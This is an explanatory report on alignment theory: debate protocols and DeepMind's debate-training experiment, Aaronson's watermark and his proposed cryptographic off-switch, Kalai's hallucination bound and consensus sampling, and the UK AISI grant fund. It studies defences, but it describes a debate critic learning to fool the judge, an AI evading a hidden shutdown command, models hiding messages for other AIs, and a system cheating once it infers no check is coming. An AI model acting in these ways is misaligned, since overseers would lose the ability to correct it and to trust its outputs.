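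The argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, is 1 divided by the best chance Bob can guarantee. It is about 3.9 for the claim with 66 papers and 50 for the claim with 50 papers. Bob can calculate both ρ and the best probabilities for his random choice by solving a linear program.

With d levels of subclaims, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For example, three levels of 99 subclaims give 970,299 final questions. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 debates, each requiring one human judgement, expose it with 95% probability. An honest Alice who knows the answers to her subclaims never loses, so one loss is enough to reject a claim.

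This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question rather than on average over many. Each debater's honest strategy also works whatever the other debater does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can work with substantially fewer human judgements for the same argument.

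That result is also discouraging because the saving over checking everything is large but polynomial, so the method cannot search exponentially large arguments, as originally hoped. To do better, researchers would have either to know something about how people judge or to find arguments with some other helpful structure.

### Doing without the second debater

Debate assumes two systems of similar ability, at least one of which is honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked when a single prover is enough. Other researchers had already proved that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle, because the result may depend on every oracle answer being right.

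The MIT team therefore assumed that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if up to some fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't later change an entry without being caught. It then proves by standard cryptographic methods that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks entries at random and asks a person those questions.

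If ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 answers, however long the list is. A prover with more than 1% of its answers wrong would go undetected about 13% of the time, or 2% if the verifier ran the protocol twice.

The contract review isn't robust, since one bad clause changes the result. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the majority answer from several people on each question could make many tasks robust, but this wouldn't save effort here. With 101 lawyers judging each clause, 51 wrong answers out of 101,000 could decide the outcome. The verifier would have to check about 4,000 answers, more than the 1,000 needed to review the contract directly.

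Another of their protocols needs only one call to the oracle and replaces the robustness assumption with a requirement that the oracle be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put into this form, but there is no obvious reason why human judgement would have it. All their protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, so they don't cover tasks that people don't know how to do at all.

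| Method | What people have to judge | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed judgements | One step | Alice can write out the whole argument |
| Doubly-efficient debate, random judgements | One step, a number of times that grows with K² | The same, with a small K |
| Prover-estimator debate | One subclaim per debate | A stable argument |
| Debate with random picks | One subclaim in each of roughly ρᵈ debates | Sensitivity of at most ρ at each of d levels |
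| Single prover, robust computation | About 2/ε answers | Up to a fraction ε of the answers can be wrong |

### Learning to debate

Most of these theorems show that good strategies exist. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines whether debaters could learn them from a judge's verdicts. It assumes that the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides. They get one verdict per question and never see the true answer.

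In some cases of this kind, competing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating pair chooses arguments that draw the most useful information out of the judge, which competing debaters have no reason to do.

Lechner and colleagues also found that learning through debate can be very sensitive to a judge's errors. For any constant d above 1, there are problems that an ideal learner can master with d mistakes when the judge is always right. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k on these problems. In ordinary online learning, the learner's error rate would eventually fall to about the judge's own. The researchers constructed these problems as worst cases, and the results don't show that language models would fail in this way.

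*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge never has to read more than log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate transcript, which is 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. This bound doesn't cover the debaters' effort. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters who follow the rules honestly can still disclose undesirable information in the transcript.

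### Experiments on language models

Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model judges answers and its verdicts serve as the reward. The model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward goes up while its answers get worse.

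Kenton's team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. In the debate version, the model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who critiqued it. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. The team used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

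| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers, a gain of two percentage points. That gain is small, but debate's effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, and accuracy fell from its peak. Adding a critic greatly delayed both declines. This is valuable because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

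The result depended on a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept Bob from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restriction of this kind, debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on a Qwen model, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

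In other experiments, on coding and logic tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. This doesn't fit the theory well, because there a weak judge relies on the exchange after the opening statements to decide.

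*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares what judges believed before and after a debate. Given the result in its title, experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help a human supervisor.

None of these experiments tests the theorems. In the Google DeepMind study, Bob criticised a whole solution once, and the judge then decided on the final answer. Nobody split a claim into subclaims, estimated their probabilities or narrowed the dispute to a single step. The recommended training for prover-estimator debate also updates Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces a strong opponent, but the experiment trained both roles at the same time. The study does support the more general idea behind debate, that a weak judge is harder to fool when an opponent points out mistakes. A test of the theorems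 would also have to measure whether models can find stable arguments for the questions people care about, and whether their estimates are good enough to protect Bob.

### Work with the UK institute, and use in training

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras all worked at Google DeepMind when they wrote the 2023 paper, so the lab paid for the first protocols through their salaries. Irving later left for the UK AI Security Institute but kept working with the other two, who stayed at the lab, and the three wrote the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. The February 2026 paper on the judge's reading time had two authors from Google DeepMind, two from the institute, and one each from the University of Haifa and Rutgers University.

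More of the theory now comes from universities. By the time the corrected version of prover-estimator debate came out, Irving had moved to Resolution, and the three new co-authors were at the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin. Brown-Cohen was the only lab employee on the paper by Li and colleagues. Scott Aaronson's grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported Li, and the US National Science Foundation supported Xun. The UK institute's Alignment Project supported Chen, Kalai and Xi.

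The training experiment is better evidence of the lab's interest than the theorems are. All eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind when they did the research, including Brown-Cohen and the safety team's leader, Rohin Shah. They also had access to the lab's own reinforcement learning algorithm and training data.

Kenton and colleagues don't report that Google has used debate to train any released Gemini model. They describe their results as a positive sign that debate is feasible, but say that developers still need a better way than word limits to balance the game. Li and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 with a similar method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

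## Theoretical computer scientists at OpenAI

In 2022 OpenAI hired Scott Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who had spent most of his career on the capabilities and limits of quantum computers, to study the theoretical foundations of alignment. His best-known result there was a way to identify text written by a language model. Later, OpenAI's salaried staff published theorems on why models state falsehoods and on how to combine several models safely when some may be dangerous.

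### Recruitment through a blog

Readers of Aaronson's blog asked what would get him to work on alignment. He answered that money mattered less than finding a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety group, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. In June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he would spend a year's leave at the company.

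Aaronson told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he had first thought the move impossible because of his family and students in Texas. OpenAI paid his salary and let him work remotely, keep running his quantum computing group and skip teaching. His one-year leave was extended to two years. He joined the Superalignment team, led by Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI broke up the team shortly before his leave ended in 2024. He had no equity because he was a temporary contractor, according to his *Openness on OpenAI*.

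Leike's group hoped Aaronson could turn the theory of weak verifiers and strong provers into a way of checking powerful AI. Paul Christiano, Aaronson's former student, had helped convince OpenAI that this theory mattered for alignment. Aaronson was less sure, and found the safety researchers he met more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was.

### His first three ideas

When Aaronson started, he listed three possible projects. One was a theory of learning in dangerous environments, where a single wrong query could be fatal. Standard learning theory is about how many examples a learner needs, and it allows the learner to make mistakes along the way. In a dangerous environment, the learner has to work out which queries are safe and use the answers to find more safe queries. He named this "Minesweeper learning", after the computer game in which players uncover squares and infer where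 the mines are.

Playing Minesweeper optimally is NP-hard, so learning of this kind can be very hard too. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, from November 2022, Aaronson said he knew of no useful bounds even on the chance of winning with optimal play. He wasn't sure the question would help with AI safety, and he did not mention it in a 2025 talk reviewing his alignment work.

Another idea was to define what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and to ask how hard such explanations are to find. He made little progress on this at OpenAI. Most advances in interpretability came from trying methods on real networks without a guarantee that they would work, and the company had hundreds of engineers who were better at that than he was.

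Aaronson returned to alignment theory after he left OpenAI. Christiano had asked about neural networks that never produce some bad output, although a random network would almost certainly produce it on at least one input. He conjectured that such a coincidence always has a short, checkable explanation. In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), Aaronson explained that he and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, had worked out which random networks the question makes sense for. In some networks, nearly every input gives the same output, which usually makes the question impossible to answer.

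Aaronson and Dunbar studied networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep. They proved that the outputs for different inputs become independent exactly when the function each artificial neuron applies averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a popular choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only after a suitable constant is subtracted. Their theorem makes Christiano's question precise for these networks but does not answer it, and Aaronson doubts the conjecture.

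OpenAI's alignment team was most excited by the remaining idea, using weak agents to verify strong ones, but Aaronson never got it beyond an analogy. The theorems he hoped to use depend on rewriting a claim as algebra. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will do what I want" in that form, and he suspected that doing so was most of the problem. In their weekly calls, Sutskever would praise Aaronson's concrete projects and then ask him for the mathematical definition of goodness.

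Aaronson also proposed a cryptographic off-switch. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues had argued that the trainer of certain simple networks can plant an undetectable *backdoor*, a secret input that triggers behaviour of the trainer's choice. To find it, even someone who can read every weight would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Aaronson suggested planting a shutdown command this way, so that an AI could not find it by examining itself.

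The proposal would address an agent's incentive to disable its off-switch, but an AI might be able to remove a command it cannot detect. It could add a filter that blocks its own shutdown, or train a successor that lacks the backdoor. Aaronson acknowledged both problems, and in 2025 he noted that other researchers had found technical issues in the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues.

### How the watermark works

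Aaronson made more progress when he asked how people would misuse GPT, OpenAI's language model. Most of the misuses he could think of, such as plagiarism and mass propaganda, required hiding that an AI had written the text. In the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, he designed a statistical watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words.

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and separate software then draws one at random. Aaronson's scheme changes only how that software draws the token.

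The software uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have its secret key. For each candidate token i, it applies this function to the candidate and the few tokens before it, five in all in the version he described in 2023. The result is a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If the network gave the candidate probability pᵢ, the software chooses the token with the largest value of

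rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose a sentence begins "The cat slept on the" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60² = 0.36 |
| mat | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.81⁴ = 0.43 |
| roof | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30⁴ = 0.008 |

The software writes "mat". An unlikely word needs a very high r to win, because its r is raised to a larger power.

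The rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it. If r is uniformly random, the chance that r^(1/p) is below some value x is xᵖ. For "mat" to win at x, its value must be near x, which has probability density 0.25 × x^(0.25 − 1), and the other two values must be below x, which has probability x^0.5 × x^0.25. Multiplying these cancels the powers of x and leaves 0.25 for every x between 0 and 1, so the total chance that "mat" wins is 0.25. The same calculation works for any number of tokens because their probabilities add up to 1.

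To test a passage, a detector recomputes r for each token that appears and adds up the scores

log(1/(1 − r)),

using natural logarithms. It needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. In the example, "mat" scores 1.66. Text written without the key averages 1 per token, since its r values are effectively random. In watermarked text, the average is 1.5 when a token with probability ½ wins and about 2.08 when one with probability ¼ wins. The example therefore averages ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 2.08 = 1.79.

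If all 100 tokens of a passage offered the same choice, ordinary text would score about 100 and watermarked text about 179, with typical fluctuations of 10 to 12. A detector with a cut-off at 135 would misclassify either kind less than once in 1,000 times. A token with probability 1 is chosen whatever its r is, so its score averages 1 with or without the watermark. A list of the first 200 prime numbers can therefore carry almost no watermark signal, because nearly every token is predictable.

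Aaronson's theorem makes this dependence precise. Let δ be the average *entropy* per token, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next choice is, and let α be the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. The number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/α).

Halving the entropy quadruples the length of text required, while cutting the acceptable error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype that seemed to need a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal.

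Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) argues that Aaronson's scheme, despite its promise of undistorted output, systematically biases what a model writes, noticeably for some prompts. The calculation above assumes that each r is freshly drawn, but the same key and the same run of tokens always produce the same r. Although a single draw has the right probabilities, repeated draws in the same context all give the same result. Aaronson suggested mixing in some truly random draws, which restores variety but weakens the watermark's signal.

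The watermark survives light editing because the score is a sum over short runs of tokens, most of which stay intact, but thorough rewriting removes it. Aaronson has suggested marking the ideas instead of the words, but he doesn't know how to do that or even how to define it. Other theorists have since worked on the problem.

### Why OpenAI held it back

The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that OpenAI staff had debated the detector for about two years and that it had been ready for about a year without being released. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one. However, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking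 Plans*.

Aaronson also gives commercial risk as a reason, since customers who hated the idea might leave for a competitor. He told Axios in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that another worry was that people trying to evade a public detector could use it too. OpenAI said in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it had put tools for images and audio first. These explanations are compatible, but the survey is probably the most revealing. If only one company watermarks its output, it bears the full commercial cost, while much of the benefit goes to teachers and readers who may not be its customers.

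Google DeepMind deployed SynthID in its Gemini models. Aaronson describes its text watermark as extremely similar to his proposal, though he complains that Google gives too little access to the detector. In 2026 Anthropic began watermarking text from its Claude models with a scheme based on SynthID. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson wrote that Anthropic credits him for the idea even though he never published a paper on it. By the time he started writing one, other researchers had already incorporated his scheme into their work and gone beyond it.

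Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act then changed the commercial incentives. It took effect on 2 August 2026 and requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that major developers introduced text watermarks in response. The European Commission's guidelines on the rule cover blocks of text as well as images and synthetic voices, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

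OpenAI followed on 5 October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The company planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks, and to let business customers anywhere turn on watermarking. It did not make watermarking a global default, and only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

OpenAI calls its method textGrain. It is unclear how much it is based on Aaronson's design, but the test results fit his theorem. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages of psychology writing, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words.

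### A theorem about hallucination

Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has studied why language models *hallucinate*, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and his OpenAI colleagues Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, argue that ordinary training makes some of these errors predictable. The paper extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024.

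The central idea is to compare writing with judging. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training distribution and half plausible errors picked uniformly at random. Suppose there are V valid statements and E possible errors. Any language model can sort this pile if it labels a statement valid whenever it would write that statement with a probability above 1/E. The theorem is that

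rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when sorting − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures *miscalibration*, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof considers the two ways to mislabel a statement. If the model labels m of the E errors as valid, it writes each of them with probability above 1/E, so it writes one of them at least m/E of the time, which is also their share of all errors. The other mistake is to label a valid statement as an error, which happens when the model gives it a probability of 1/E or less. Calibration requires the model to give these low-rated statements, valid or not, roughly the total probability they have in the data. The valid ones can have a combined probability of at most V/E, where V is the number of valid statements, so the rest must go to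 errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the statements being labeled, so the mislabeling rate within each half counts for only half of the overall rate.

A well-calibrated model that mislabels 10% of the examples must write errors about 20% of the time, provided that wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. The theorem assumes error-free training data, so its explanation of hallucination does not depend on bad data.

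The bound matters most for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. A model cannot deduce the birthday of an obscure person who never appears in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus terms that shrink as the data and the number of possible wrong answers grow. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The bound uses the facts seen once to estimate how many facts are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

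The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated because people don't usually decline to answer in its training data. Kalai and colleagues say that their bound applies to *base models*, which have learned only to imitate text. They argue that base models should be close to calibrated, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by simply rescaling its probabilities. Later training can break calibration, so it could also remove the errors.

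"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the errors that remain after post-training to the way developers grade models. Most leading benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The paper proposes telling the model a confidence level t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure would then gain an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure would lose an average of 0.6 and should abstain.

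Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes more errors, as OpenAI showed with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly but only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half of them.

The argument about grading is less certain than the mathematics. Guessing does raise expected scores under those rules, but that doesn't show that benchmarks cause models to guess. Developers also train on people's preferences, and people may prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal, in which case new benchmarks would not be enough. The theorem is also of little use where errors are easy to recognise, because the sorting rate is then close to zero, so it doesn't explain why a model sometimes contradicts a document it has just read.

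### Consensus sampling

Kalai's other theorem concerns dangers that nobody can find by reading a model's output. For example, text can carry a secret message to another AI system, much as Aaronson's watermark carries a signal that only the key holder can see. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, proposes asking several models and returning an answer only if enough of them might have given it. Zamir also co-wrote the backdoor paper that inspired Aaronson's off-switch.

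The method needs k models that can report how likely they are to give any particular answer. A developer picks a number s, the size of the group whose safety the result should match, without having to know which models belong to it. In each round, the algorithm picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer y from it. It accepts y with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) ÷ (average of all k probabilities for y).

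If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed rounds it abstains.

In an example with three models, s is 2 and the third model is compromised. Answer C looks harmless but contains a hidden message.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.295 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

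The algorithm draws y with the average probability of all three models, and the acceptance rule divides by that average, so each answer's chance of being returned in a round is the figure in the last column. Picking a model at random and using its answer would produce C 27% of the time. Consensus sampling produces C 1% of the time in one round and 1.8% of the time in five. The chance of abstaining after five rounds is 1.7%.

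The main theorem bounds the chance of an unsafe answer by R times the average risk of the safest s models. For any answer, the average of the s lowest model probabilities is no higher than the average for the safest s models. Summing over all unsafe answers bounds the risk of one round, and R rounds can multiply that risk by at most R. In the example, the two safest models have an average risk of 1%, so the bound for five rounds is 5%. The proof doesn't require a definition of "unsafe" or a way to recognise unsafe answers.

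The guarantee depends on how safe the safest group of models is. If every model learned the same hidden flaw, perhaps from similar training data, the algorithm would pass it on. Risk can also build up over many uses. The algorithm abstains too often to be of much use unless the safe models give substantial probability to the same answers. That is plausible for short answers but much less so for an essay, since two good models will rarely have a realistic chance of writing the same thousand words. Developers would also need exact output probabilities from several models, which may belong to competitors.

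### Foundations or nearer problems

Aaronson was meant to work on the foundations of alignment at OpenAI, but his main product there was a tool against plagiarism and propaganda. He defended this choice to Filan, saying that a researcher should start with a problem that is "more annoying than existential" because a specific target makes it clear which theoretical tools might help. He thinks science needs either experiments or a clear mathematical theory to correct its mistakes, and that alignment had long had neither.

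Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment objected to his watermarking work, saying they wanted to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not to stop students from cheating. He replied that watermarking raises the general question of whether a developer can mark an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable. This is a good defence of the research topic but a weaker one of his own scheme, which works only while the developer controls the software that draws each token. A stolen copy of the model would produce text without the watermark, and Aaronson said in 2023 that he did not know how to build the watermark into a model's weights.

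Kalai's work divides in a similar way. The hallucination theorem is about the reliability of ordinary products, but the argument on grading describes a standard alignment problem, in which a system learns what its graders reward instead of what people want. Consensus sampling is closer to Aaronson's original brief, since it is meant to work even if a model is hiding something. Kalai was the only one of the consensus sampling paper's three authors at OpenAI.

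When Aaronson announced his leave, some people suspected that OpenAI wanted him mainly for show. He answered that he could not prove them wrong and that people would have to judge him by his work, but he said he would not have joined unless the staff had impressed him with their detailed, open-ended interest in the questions. In 2024 he wrote that in two years he had never found a private meeting where insiders laughed at people who took safety seriously, though he admitted that he had mostly dealt with safety researchers. One reader replied that technology companies often keep "science projects" to placate senior technical staff, even when nobody mocks the work.

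OpenAI gave Aaronson more support than it would have needed to if it had only wanted to be associated with his name. Its chief scientist spoke to him every week, and one of its engineers built his prototype. But OpenAI left a working tool unused until a law required something like it. The people who recruited him were probably sincere, and had less say over the product than over the research.

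## Lab grants to outside theorists

OpenAI has employed theorists such as Scott Aaronson and Adam Kalai, and has also funded research outside the company. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Only some of the fund's projects are theoretical.

### How the fund works

UK AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the early partners. The fund supports work on stopping AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and on building systems that don't try to.

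From the start, the fund favoured theory more than the labs' own research does. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* includes computational complexity, cryptography and economic theory, and its *Our priority research areas* orders the topics roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The institute was also working on the theory of debate with Google DeepMind. Computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, one of the fund's advisers, argued on UK AISI's website that provable guarantees suit alignment because a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure" from a system that searches hard for any weakness.

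UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It announced 60 grants in February 2026. By then, new backers had raised the total funding to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Individual grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing resources and advice from the institute's researchers.

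### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's $7.5 million was worth about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. OpenAI said the money would let the fund support more of the proposals that had already passed review. At the average grant size, it would pay for about 12 of them.

OpenAI justified the grant partly as a division of labour. Labs are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Independent researchers can test different assumptions and pursue "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" that may not fit any one company's plans.

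OpenAI also meant the grant as a hedge. It argued that progress towards human-level AI might depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, so some research should still matter if today's main methods don't scale as expected. It wanted this work to be "uncorrelated" with its own, so that the two would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

The hedge's value depends on whether good behaviour in today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist when the fund launched, told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei had disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained to behave well would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected a sharp change beyond human level, where developers have no data.

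Irving gave Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022, as an example of bad generalisation. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after some training on poetry it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer replied that more capable models should generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but said that developers rely on this too much. Sparrow is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, but it shows how a safeguard can fail in a new setting.

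Irving sees theory as one way to study systems that don't exist yet. A researcher can write a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and check whether a method of supervising it would work. The method may still fail in practice if the model leaves out something important, but if it fails in the model, developers can learn about a problem before they encounter it.

OpenAI said it would not influence which projects were selected, but one of its board members, Zico Kolter, had been on the fund's advisory board since the launch. The UK government also lists Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind as an adviser. The advisers help set the fund's direction, but their presence is not evidence that either company picked grants.

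### Anthropic's contribution

Anthropic seems to have contributed computing resources to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Transformer reported at the launch that AWS and Anthropic would provide "dedicated compute resources". The project offers grant recipients cloud computing and API credits (prepaid access to AI models). Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, so it probably supplied some of the credits. In its announcements, UK AISI gives the amount of OpenAI's contribution but not of Anthropic's.

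Credits like these are most obviously useful for experiments, but they may increasingly help theorists too. Resolution, Irving's new organisation, points to the AI disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture as a sign that models can now contribute to mathematical research.

### How many projects are theoretical

UK AISI's announcement doesn't divide the 60 projects into theory and experiment, but public descriptions of ten projects allow a rough count. UK AISI describes three, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two, and *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, from the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE, 2026), names another. The other four are Canadian projects described by Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. They belong to the same programme, though it is unclear whether the total of 60 includes them. Each of these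 four receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year.

In this count, a project is mainly theoretical if its main planned result is a mathematical model, a proof or a formal framework rather than an AI system, a dataset or an experiment.

| Project | Researchers | Planned result | Mainly theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Economic models of how incentives, information and memory affect AI behaviour | Yes |
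| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy | A general model of how training can produce a dangerous system | Yes |
| Game-theoretic safety guarantees | Zhijing Jin | Provable guarantees for settings with several AI agents | Yes |
| Fine-tuning against resistant behaviours | Linglong Kong | A statistical framework for deciding whether corrective training is trustworthy | Yes |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | An account of what data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Unclear |
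| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Not stated | Unclear |
| Rare event risks | Bei Jiang | Estimates of very low failure rates | Unclear |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | An AI system designed to be safe | No |
| Energy Conserving Descent | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Large-scale tests of a training method | No |
| Simulated physics data | Yonatan Kahn | Data with a known underlying structure, for testing theories of learning | No |

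Between four and seven of the ten are mainly theoretical. These projects are not a random sample, so the share among all 60 could be quite different. Still, theory was a substantial part of the fund, unlike in the 2024 survey of the labs' own safety papers.

The fund's published results are also a mix of theory and experiment. It supported the MIT team's proofs about replacing debate with a single prover, and it helped pay for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an experimental paper on a training stage that OpenAI's alignment researchers had already studied. Some of the money has therefore gone to research close to what the labs already do.

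### Memory, rare failures and predictable training

Bergemann and Morris work on information design, the study of how someone who controls what others know can influence what they do. Developers can make an AI system forget, an unusual form of this control that the project calls "memory design".

A small example with made-up numbers shows why forgetting could help. An AI system does two identical jobs, and its developers secretly check one of them at random. The system gains 1 if it cheats on the unchecked job and loses 2 if it cheats on the checked one. After each job, the system finds out whether the developers checked that job.

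If the system forgets each job as soon as it ends, it can't tell which of the two it is doing. It then always faces a ½ chance of a check, so cheating is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½ on average, and it never cheats. A system that remembers is honest on the first job for the same reason. But half the time the developers check that job, and the system then cheats on the second because it remembers the check and faces no chance of another.

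More generally, if the chance of a check is p, the gain from cheating is g and the penalty is c, the system stays honest when

p × c > (1 − p) × g.

Memory can push the system's estimate of p down to zero. Forgetting also removes useful information about the job and the user, and it works only if the system can't recognise a check from the job itself.

Jiang's project is about failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model fails once in a million requests, 10,000 tests will miss the problem 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

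Statisticians have tools for such problems, but Brooks describes these tools as underused in evaluating language models. One standard tool is *importance sampling*, in which testers try risky cases more often than they occur in practice, then correct for the difference. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules, 1% of these attempts succeed, and the model never fails otherwise. Testers who make 10,000 attempts will see about 100 failures. Multiplying the 1% failure rate by the one-in-10,000 frequency gives the correct overall rate of one in a million. The estimate will be too low if the model also fails in ways the testers did not think to try.

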